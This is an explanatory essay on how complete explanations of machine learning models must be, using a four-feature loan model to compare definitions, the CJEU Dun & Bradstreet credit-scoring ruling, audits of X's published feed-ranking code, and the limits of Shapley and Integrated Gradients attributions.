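# How Complete Must an Explanation of a Machine Learning Model Be? From Full Disclosure to a Single Feature

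## What does it mean for an explanation to be complete?

A machine learning model is a computer program that takes in facts about a case, called features, and calculates an output, such as a label for a photograph or a yes or no to a loan application. Researchers call the output a prediction, even when it isn't a forecast. The model's designers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters, until the outputs fit a collection of past cases. Machinelearning Subwiki's *Model parameter* defines parameters as initially unknown quantities whose values, once chosen, give one specific function from inputs to outputs.

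A model may have four parameters or billions. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image. Nobody reads a calculation of that size, so people who build, check or are affected by such models rely on explanations of them. The field that produces these explanations is called explainable AI.

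*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of "(aspects of) the reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" of a model in terms that humans can understand. The bracketed words leave open how much of the model an explanation must cover, and in practice this varies widely. A lender could give full disclosure by handing over every operation and parameter of its credit model, or it could tell the applicant only that their debt was too high.

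Most methods fall between full disclosure and a single feature. Gilpin and colleagues describe two main ways to reduce a network's operations to something readable. One is to build a simpler model that behaves similarly, called a proxy or surrogate model. The method LIME does this for the neighbourhood of a single input. It varies the input slightly, records how the outputs change, and fits a small linear formula to the results. The other way is to mark the part of the computation that mattered most, for example by colouring the pixels that most influenced a photograph's label.

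An explanation's completeness is how much of the model, or of a single prediction, it covers. Researchers roughly agree on this but differ on what to count, so an explanation can be fully complete by one definition and score close to zero by another.

### A loan model with four features

A model small enough to check by hand makes the definitions easier to compare. Suppose a lender records four yes-or-no features for each applicant, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (I), clean payment history (H), high debt (D) and collateral (C), meaning property that the lender can seize if the borrower stops paying. The model computes

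Score = 2I + 2H − 3D(1 − C)

and approves anyone who scores 2 or more. Steady income and a clean history earn 2 points each. High debt costs 3 points, but only without collateral, since the factor (1 − C) becomes 0 when C is 1 and wipes out the penalty.

One applicant has a steady income, a blemished payment history, high debt and no collateral. The first row of the table gives her result, and the other rows change one feature at a time.

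| Case | I | H | D | C | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she applied | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Refuse |
| Without the steady income | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | Refuse |
| With a clean history | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| Without the high debt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Approve |
| With collateral | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Approve |

She would have gotten the loan with either less debt or some collateral. A clean payment history would still have left her one point short.

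### Anticipating what a model will do

Gilpin and colleagues define one explanation as more complete than another if it allows someone to anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They add that revealing all the mathematical operations and parameters of a self-contained program, such as a neural network, always gives a perfectly complete explanation. The loan formula, together with its cut-off, is an explanation of this kind, and anyone who has it can work out the decision for all 16 combinations of the four features. Someone who knows only that a clean history earns 2 points can work out how a score will change when the history changes, but can't work out any of the decisions.

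Gilpin and colleagues contrast completeness with interpretability, or comprehensibility, which requires a description simple enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary that means something to that person. They consider the two hard to achieve together, because the most accurate explanations are not easy for people to interpret and the easiest descriptions often have no predictive power. The loan formula is both complete and interpretable, but it has only four features, and Gilpin and colleagues have systems like ResNet in mind. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, find the same tension between a concise explanation and an accurate one. They think the hard part of explaining a system too complex to understand without approximation is deciding which details to omit.

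Gilpin's definition is somewhat ambiguous. The same passage gives the goal of completeness as describing a system's operation accurately, so "completeness" refers both to how much an explanation covers and to whether it is true. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) calls the property fidelity, the more common term, and splits it into two parts taken from an older paper on music recommendations.

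### The whole truth, and nothing but the truth

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic. A deductive system is sound if every statement it can generate is true, and complete if it can generate every true statement. In an explanation, soundness is the extent to which each component is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system ("the whole truth").

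They illustrate how an explanation can fall short on each. If a system adds up weighted features but its explanation presents a set of rules, the explanation is less sound. If a system bases its recommendations on a group of similar users, as the music recommender in their experiment partly did, an explanation that lists only some of those users is less complete. Designers can choose the levels of soundness and completeness independently.

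Explanations of the loan model can fail in the same two ways. "A steady income adds 2 points" is sound but very incomplete. "The model refuses everyone with high debt" is unsound, because three of the eight possible kinds of applicant with high debt get the loan, namely those with collateral and at least one of the two good marks. Adding true statements would make the first explanation more complete, but it would not make the second sound.

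Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 papers that introduce ways of measuring the quality of explanations, and merged soundness (which they call correctness) and completeness into a single criterion. They accept that the two differ in principle. A heatmap that marks only one of several relevant features is correct but incomplete, while one that marks all the relevant features along with some irrelevant ones is complete but partly incorrect. But they argue that either fault misrepresents the model, and that in practice nobody can evaluate one in isolation from the other. They also show that completeness is worth little by itself, since a heatmap that highlights an entire photograph includes everything that mattered but is hardly concise and is probably wrong about many of the pixels.

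Treating correctness and completeness as one property seems premature, though, because the same review lists separate tests for them. To check correctness, an evaluator deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest and looks for a sharp drop in the model's performance. To check completeness, the evaluator deletes the lowest-ranked features first and checks that performance holds up. Deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, which is a known weakness, but the two tests do detect different faults. Nobody needs such tests for the loan model, because anyone can check each statement against the formula. The two properties are hard to separate in large networks because there is no known right answer to compare an explanation with, and that is a problem of measurement more than of definition.

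### Inside the model and at its output

An explanation may also cover a model's output thoroughly and its internal workings not at all, or the reverse. Nauta and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of completeness. Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the model's entire internal workings. Output-completeness is the extent to which it covers the model's output, meaning how well it agrees with the model's predictions.

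Nauta and colleagues put white-box models, such as scoring sheets and linear regressions, at the top of the reasoning scale. People are meant to read these models directly, and they are fully reasoning-complete by definition because the model is its own explanation. At the bottom are global surrogates, which are trained to reproduce a black box's predictions without regard to how it arrives at them. A surrogate can match nearly all of the black box's outputs while computing them differently. Nauta and colleagues treat the position on this scale as a design choice. They observe that researchers often assess it only qualitatively, though agreement with the outputs is easier to measure.

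*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in recent work on the insides of neural networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match too. The parallel is inexact, because these terms concern how closely the explanation matches the model, while Nauta's concern how much the explanation covers.

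*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a test for whether an explanation covers the inside of a model. A model passes only if every part and every required combination of parts has a valid description. The loan model shows why combinations matter. "High debt counts against an applicant" and "collateral counts in her favour" mention both features but leave out how they interact. Collateral cancels the debt penalty but does nothing for an applicant without high debt. An explanation can also cover everything without being informative. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of describing a component as "a mathematical function", which is valid but trivial.

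The loan model can be explained in one sentence: approve if income or history is good, unless debt is high and there is no collateral. This explanation has much lower reasoning-completeness than the formula but the same output-completeness, at least for decisions.

The sentence reproduces every decision the formula makes, although it contains no weights, addition or cut-off. Applicants with high debt and no collateral lose 3 points and can earn at most 4, so they score 1 or below and the model refuses them all. Everyone else scores 0, 2 or 4, so an applicant with one good mark reaches the cut-off and an applicant with none falls short. Over the 16 combinations, the sentence and the formula approve the same nine and refuse the same seven.

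The sentence sorts the formula's six possible scores (−3, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 4) into two groups, but it does not reproduce the scores themselves. An applicant who wants to know whether she will get the loan doesn't need them, but a lender who sets interest rates by score does. So does anyone who wants to know what would happen under a different cut-off. If the lender lowered it to 1, for example, an applicant with a steady income, a clean history, high debt and no collateral would get her loan, and the sentence would be wrong about her.

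Completeness, then, depends on what someone wants explained. Markus and colleagues define it more strictly than Gilpin does, requiring an explanation to provide enough information to compute the output for a given input. By this definition, the one-sentence rule is a complete explanation of the decision but not of the score.

Naming a single feature is another kind of extreme. "Refused because of high debt" describes almost none of the calculation and accounts for little of the output. If it is turned into a rule for everybody (approve exactly when debt is not high), it agrees with the model on 11 of the 16 combinations, while approving everyone would agree on nine. A rule based only on income, history or collateral would also agree on 11, so by this measure there is no reason to name debt over any of the others.

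The statement is true if it is read as applying only to this applicant, because she would have received her loan without the high debt. It omits that collateral would also have secured the loan. Kulesza and colleagues used a one-feature decision tree as their example of low soundness because it stood in for a recommender with a hundred larger trees. The same short explanation can be unsound or only incomplete, depending on how broadly a reader interprets it.

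### One prediction or all of them

A local explanation, such as a remark about one applicant, covers a single prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Most methods in the literature that Nauta and colleagues surveyed explain single predictions.

A local explanation can be complete for the one prediction it covers. This applicant received two points for income, none for history and minus 3 for debt without collateral, for a total of −1. These points fully explain the applicant's score but leave much unknown about how the model treats other people. Markus and colleagues note that people can also apply global explanations to individual cases, with some loss of accuracy. A model that is readable in itself serves as both a local and a global explanation, so there is no need to choose between them.

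"All inputs" can also mean either every possible input or only those that occur in practice. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes global methods as focusing on datasets, which hold only the cases that occurred. Gauderis and colleagues likewise define faithfulness relative to a distribution of data. Suppose that hardly any of the lender's applicants have collateral. A shorter sentence, "approve if income or history is good, unless debt is high", would then get almost every actual decision right, although it fails on three of the 16 possible combinations. For example, it wrongly rejects an applicant with high debt, a steady income and a house to pledge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the same concern about networks, noting that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs.

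### Narrower uses of the word

Some technical literatures use "completeness" to mean something narrower than the whole truth. For example, an attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. The completeness axiom for attributions requires only that these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction.

Completeness can also be about what a circuit leaves out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of a network's computational graph whose components jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets out a test in which a researcher replaces the internal variables outside the explanation with values from a baseline distribution, then checks whether the variables inside it carry enough information to compute the behaviour. If the explanation passes, it is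 sufficient for that behaviour, which may be a very small part of what the network does.

Work that explains networks through human-readable concepts uses a notion of completeness close to output-completeness but less strict. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) starts from a set of concepts, allows any function to turn them into predictions, and measures the root-mean-square error between the best such function's predictions and the model's outputs. An error of zero means that the concepts retain enough information to recover the outputs, though the network itself may combine them differently.

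In the loan model, the two concepts "at least one good mark" and "high debt without collateral" determine every decision, so the error for decisions is zero. They do not determine the scores, because they don't distinguish an applicant with one good mark from an applicant with two. If all 16 combinations are equally common, even the best function of these two concepts predicts the scores with an error of about 0.8 points.

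### Whether a person can work through it

Gilpin's definition doesn't specify whether a person or a computer does the anticipating. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a test for the case where a person does it, called simulatability. A model is transparent in this strict sense if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan model passes because a person can do this in seconds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's definition, and limits the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

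A model's type does not guarantee that it is transparent. Lipton points out that a linear formula with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Following one case from the root of a decision tree to a leaf may take only a few steps even when the tree is far too large for anyone to survey, so a person might be able to simulate any single prediction without grasping the whole model. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to make a prediction.

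Weld and Bansal prefer another criterion, whether a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. Anyone who can simulate a model can do this, but the reverse does not hold. Their example is a text classifier that adds up evidence from thousands of words to judge whether a passage is positive or negative. Nobody would want to compute its output by hand, but the weight of any one word shows what would happen if the word were absent. By this criterion, the loan model is a little harder to understand than its size suggests. A clean history always adds 2 points, but high debt subtracts either 3 points or none, and a person has to know about the collateral to tell which.

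An explanation can be complete in Gilpin's sense without meeting either criterion. A full list of ResNet's operations and parameters would be a perfectly complete explanation of ResNet, but a person performing one operation per second would need more than 300 years to apply them to a single photograph.

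## Does disclosing a whole model explain its decisions?

Companies already publish some very large models, but having the files does not bring people much closer to knowing why the models respond as they do. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 20,000 times as many as ResNet. Gilpin and colleagues call revealing all of a model's operations and parameters a perfectly complete explanation. The download meets that definition, since anyone with enough computing power can use it to calculate the model's response to any text.

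### Tracing a calculation and knowing its rule

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others.

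The loan model's formula and cut-off provide functional transparency, and a short program that applies them would be easy to follow. But neither the formula nor the program contains information about a particular run. If a clerk had ticked "high debt" by mistake, studying the formula would not show the applicant why the lender refused her.

Full disclosure explains less about a neural network. Creel accepts that someone with the input and the weights (the network's parameters) could trace the response of every neuron, at least in a smaller network, to reach the final classification. In that sense, they would know how the code works. Except in the smallest networks, however, they could not predict the result without tracing every step, and afterwards they still would not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. They would therefore lack functional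 transparency. Knowing how the network was trained doesn't provide it either, because a machine learning system involves two algorithms, a learning algorithm and the algorithm it produces, and people usually understand only the first.

Creel thinks step-by-step tracing is too weak a test. Every program passes it in a minimal sense, because the path of execution always exists, and a person could check each step without understanding how the steps work together.

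Published code can also contain errors that its readers miss. Creel describes two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, whose coding errors went unnoticed until scientists computed the same function with both and compared the results. Cosmic rays can also corrupt data by flipping bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and because this fault is not in the code, only knowledge of the particular run would reveal it.

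### The refused phone contract

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), had to decide in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) how much of a scoring method a company must explain to the person it scored. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

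The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating it. Such a statement can be true and still explain very little. In the loan model, for example, income and payment history carry equal weight, but nobody could work out from that why the lender refused the applicant. The information the company gave CK also seemed to be wrong, because the score it sent her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

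An Austrian federal court ruled for CK in October 2019. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing further, and CK brought a court action to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court that heard it needed to know exactly what to make the company hand over, so it appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

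- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this. In Creel's terms, the expert was asking for both the algorithm and a record of the run.

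On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The court found that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). It reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it. A company must still provide an explanation when its method is complex.

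The court instead wanted CK to get an explanation that let her understand which of her personal data the company had used and how. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in those data would have changed the result. The loan applicant, for example, could be told that she would have gotten the loan with less debt or with collateral. She could act on that explanation, or dispute it if her debt was lower than the lender thought, without seeing the formula.

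The judgment holds that a complex formula is not enough by itself, but it does not rule out giving people formulas. It also cites official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. The loan formula is simple, so a lender who sent it with the applicant's four recorded values might well satisfy the court.

Unlike the expert's proposal, a short explanation does not let CK verify the company's account, and the court dealt with this problem in other ways. CK has a separate right to see the personal data held about her, including the credit profile that the phone operator relied on, and check that they are correct. The company must also explain why its "equal weighting" produced a different result from the actual assessment. If it believes that the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to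 the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR.

So the person affected gets a short explanation, and an authority or a judge may see the rest. This division seems sensible, although CK has to rely on them to check the explanation against the formula.

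Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has since added a second right to an explanation. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, and covers decisions based on their output that significantly affect people. The organisation using the system must explain clearly what role the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This is again a summary rather than full disclosure, much like the reasons US lenders must give for refusing credit. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

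It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III. The delay may not formally extend to Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the act. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so it will be difficult to use before the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

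### Uses of a disclosed model

Even if a formula is a poor explanation for the person affected, it is a good source of other explanations. Anyone who has the loan formula can work out the one-sentence rule, the applicant's points and the changes that would have gotten her the loan, but none of these is enough to recover the formula. The formula also lets people catch false explanations. If the lender told the applicant that collateral would have made no difference, she or her adviser could put C = 1 into the formula, get a score of 2 and show that the lender was wrong.

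Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to win users' trust with a simplified description whose limitations those users can't understand, and worse to design the description to hide undesirable features of the system. They recommend that systems offer more detailed and complete descriptions alongside simple ones. Someone with access to the whole model can check whether a simple description conceals anything important, even if most users never do.

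Auditors can also learn things by inspecting a system's internals that they can't learn by watching its behavior. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, point out that outside experiments can establish how a system behaves but not why. They also cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which inspected source code. Evidence about what auditors gain from disclosure is therefore scarce, and much of it comes from the social network X.

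### What outsiders learned from X's code

In March 2023, X, then called Twitter, published much of the code that chose and ranked posts for users' feeds. For each post, the system predicted the probability that a user would like it, retweet it, reply to it and so on. It multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results to get the post's score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. A 1 percent chance of a reply thus added as much to the score as a 27 percent chance of a like.

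Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, considered these weights the most important thing that Twitter revealed. Twitter adjusted them too often to keep them in the code, so it published them separately. It withheld the trained models that predicted the probabilities and the data needed to train them, which Narayanan attributed to users' privacy. Outsiders had the code that trained the models, but without the trained models they couldn't find out why the system had recommended a particular tweet to a particular person.

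Narayanan also shows how easily people could misread the parts that were public. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by 2 to 4, but this did not mean that two to four times as many people saw them. A higher score affects a tweet's reach through a feedback loop with users' reactions, and only Twitter could measure the result.

The scoring rule was still enough for some useful research. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking system from the published design, calibrated a simulation on tweets about the 2024 US election, and compared different ways of combining the predictions. They were interested in how a sum lets one kind of reaction stand in for another, so that a post can rank highly on predicted likes alone. This favours posts that people react to without much thought. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of engagement for those linking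 to low-credibility sources and 46.4 percent for those linking to high-credibility ones.

In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it. Holding back tweets that the system expected to draw too few replies and quotes did reduce the advantage. These results are good evidence about the scoring rule, which X had disclosed, but weaker evidence about X's actual feed, because Li and Gao had to supply their own trained model and simulate the users.

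X published a major update in 2025 containing about 615,000 lines of code, and Bekavac and Mayer examined how much of it an auditor could use. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back until they reached its source or ran out of published material. They had to stop at 13 points where code still in use depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released.

They could inspect some components completely, such as the rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old. For others, they could see the logic but not the numbers. All 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, which would give every post a weighted sum of zero, and X kept the real values elsewhere. A lender could do the same by publishing Score = aI + bH − cD(1 − C) without giving a, b, c or the cut-off. An applicant would learn that high debt counts against people without collateral, but not whether she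 would get the loan.

Other components were missing from the release entirely. The published code relied on an external model to predict reactions and on labels from Grok, X's language model, to filter posts. An auditor could see that the system had a filter for posts labelled as spam, but not why Grok applied that label. Bekavac and Mayer could confirm that the ranking model used an author's paid verification as an input, but not whether it raised or lowered a post's score.

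These gaps matter because Gilpin's claim is about a "self-contained" program. X's ranking system depends on other services and on settings that can change while the code stays the same, so it is not self-contained. To disclose everything that determines a ranking, X would have to release far more than the program.

The audit still revealed details that observers of the feed could hardly have known. One of Grok's labels records a post's political leaning, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for measurement and does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But they also found code that can log how many posts of each leaning a user receives. This logging is off by default, and they could not determine whether X had switched it on or whether unreleased systems used the logs.

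Having more code can also mislead auditors. X's release still contained code from 2023 that the current system no longer used, including some of the boosts for verified authors. This code referred to 36 parameters that the release did not define. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have mistaken these for real gaps if they had not checked which code the live system could reach. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes, which was CK's problem with her "equal weighting".

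In January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish all the code that determines which posts X recommends (PPC Land, 2026). The release that followed described a new ranking system based on Grok, but in some ways it was less informative than the 2023 release. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X left out the weights, citing security, and provided neither a trained model nor information about the training data. In May, X (2026) added a small trained model with two layers so that outsiders could run the system from end to end.

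Li and Gao note that a much larger release in August finally included the weights, and that the weight for a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it feared spammers would use them to avoid detection.

Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said he wanted people to be able to answer the question "Why am I seeing this post?" for themselves. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) also reports that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system before the release. This is an improvement on 2023 and makes experiments like Li and Gao's easier. But a model that researchers train themselves has different parameters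 from the one that ranked a given user's feed. To explain why one post appeared, they would need the parameters and settings in use at that moment, the user's history, and the other posts competing for the same place.

When X released the code, it also began testing a page where some users can look up labels that may limit how many people see their accounts and recent posts. In Creel's terms, the page offers a small amount of run transparency. A user can find out that a post carries a label, but if the label came from one of the withheld Grok systems, the user can't learn why the post received it from either the page or the published code.

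## What is missing from attributions that add up to the whole prediction?

A lender that wants to keep its formula secret could give each applicant an attribution of her score. An attribution has one number per feature, however many parameters the model has, and the best-known methods guarantee that these numbers add up to the whole prediction.

That guarantee has an exact meaning. An attribution explains why the output for one input differs from the output for another input, the baseline. For a photograph the baseline is often an all-black image, and for a loan it could be another applicant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. If F is the model, x the input, x′ the baseline and a₁ to aₙ the attributions of the n features,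 the completeness axiom requires that

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this axiom a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think the check matters most when people use the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the axiom also gives each attribution a unit. An attribution of −2 stands for two points of the difference.

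Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with an ideal customer who has a steady income, a clean history, no high debt and some collateral. The ideal customer scores 4 and the applicant scores −1, so her attributions must add up to −5.

### Dividing up the five points

The axiom fixes the total but leaves open how to divide it. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues designed for neural networks, moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, changing all the features at once, and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way:

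aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of each feature's slope times its total change from baseline to input. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). Integrating it term by term gives the attributions, so they must add up to F(x) − F(x′). The same argument works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, though different paths can divide the total differently among the features.

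In the loan example, income stays at 1 while H = 1 − α, D = α and C = 1 − α, so the score along the line is 4 − 2α − 3α². History contributes −2. The slope for debt is −3(1 − C) = −3α, which integrates to −1.5. The slope for collateral is 3D = 3α, but collateral falls from 1 to 0, so it also contributes −1.5.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among the people who incur it. To calculate them for a model, start from the baseline, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time in a random order, and credit each feature with the change in score when it switches. Then average over all possible orders. In any one order the steps lead from the baseline's score to the applicant's, so they add up to the full difference, and so do their averages. As a formula,

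aᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over the sets of features that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Losing the clean history lowers the score by 2 points in every order. If debt switches before collateral, the score doesn't change at first, because the collateral still cancels the penalty, but it drops by 3 when the collateral is lost. If collateral switches first, the score doesn't change until debt switches, and then it drops by 3. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so debt and collateral get −1.5 each. Both methods therefore give history −2, debt −1.5, collateral −1.5 and income 0.

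Methods whose attributions add up to the whole prediction can still divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the first number all the credit because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between the baseline and the input, while Shapley values give each number half. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

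### Reading the numbers as advice

An applicant who received these attributions would probably conclude that her payment history did the most harm and that she should repair it first. But she would still be refused with a clean history, whereas reducing her debt or offering some collateral would get her the loan. Either change would add 3 points, twice its attribution, and making both would add no more than making one.

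The attributions correctly add up to the whole prediction, but they leave out the interaction between debt and collateral. An attribution cannot show that repairing either one removes the whole 3-point penalty, so it divides the penalty between them.

A rival lender might use a different model with the same cut-off:

Score = 2I + 2H − 1.5D − 1.5(1 − C)

This model also gives the ideal customer 4 and the applicant −1, and both methods produce the same four attributions as before. But at the rival, either less debt or some collateral would raise her score only to 0.5, and no single change would get her the loan. She cannot tell from the attributions which kind of lender she is dealing with.

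### The choice of baseline

The ideal customer was only one possible baseline. The table gives the applicant's Shapley values against several others, ending with an average over all 16 combinations of features.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Total to divide | Income | History | Debt | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good income and history, no high debt, collateral | 4 | −5 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
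| Good income and history, no high debt, no collateral | 4 | −5 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Good income and history, high debt, collateral | 4 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| All four features 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Average of all 16 combinations | 1.25 | −2.25 | +1 | −1 | −1.125 | −1.125 |

The model rates the three baseline customers who score 4 equally, yet the blame shifts from debt to collateral depending on which one the lender picks. When the baseline is the average, history no longer has the largest negative share.

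Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal, such as the black image. Three combinations of the loan features score exactly zero, and using them as baselines gives different attributions for debt and collateral, in the same way as using the three that score 4. The natural choice is probably the applicant with all four features at 0. With her as the baseline, collateral gets an attribution of 0 because neither applicant has any, even though pledging some would have reversed the decision.

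In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to average predictions. They argue that only one way of dividing the total satisfies completeness (which they call local accuracy) and two other reasonable conditions. Missing features must get nothing, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) revisits the claim because the original paper did not prove it in full.

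But the result holds only once someone has decided what the model outputs when a feature is "missing". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list many ways to decide this and therefore call the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. One way is to average the model's output over the people in the data who share the applicant's known features. When they tried this on a linear model of diabetes that used three of the ten available features, the seven unused features received non-zero attributions. Baseline Shapley, the version in the first four rows of the table, gave those features zero.

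The answer also depends on which output the lender explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature, and even the sign of an attribution, can change between a model's probability and its final decision. If the loan model's output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the applicant's Shapley values against the ideal customer become 0 for history and −0.5 each for debt and collateral. These values are a much better guide than the attributions for the score, because history makes no difference to the decision here. But they still don't show that fixing either debt or collateral alone would be enough for approval. Integrated Gradients can't be used on the decision, because its completeness proof requires an output without jumps.

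### When attributions are no better than guessing

The two lenders with identical attributions are an example of a general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider all methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

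They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. For each hypothesis, they take the probability that the user's test is right in the worst case over all the models that fit that hypothesis. They prove that the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which is the total for flipping a coin.

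The proof relies on the fact that a model can behave differently near the input and far from it. Suppose a lender scores people on savings alone and compares an applicant who has $10,000 with someone who has nothing. One model gives half a point for every $1,000. Another gives a full point for every $1,000 up to $7,500 and subtracts a point for every $1,000 after that. Both models score the applicant 5 and the person with nothing 0, so any complete method must attribute 5 points to savings. Yet saving a little more would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution.

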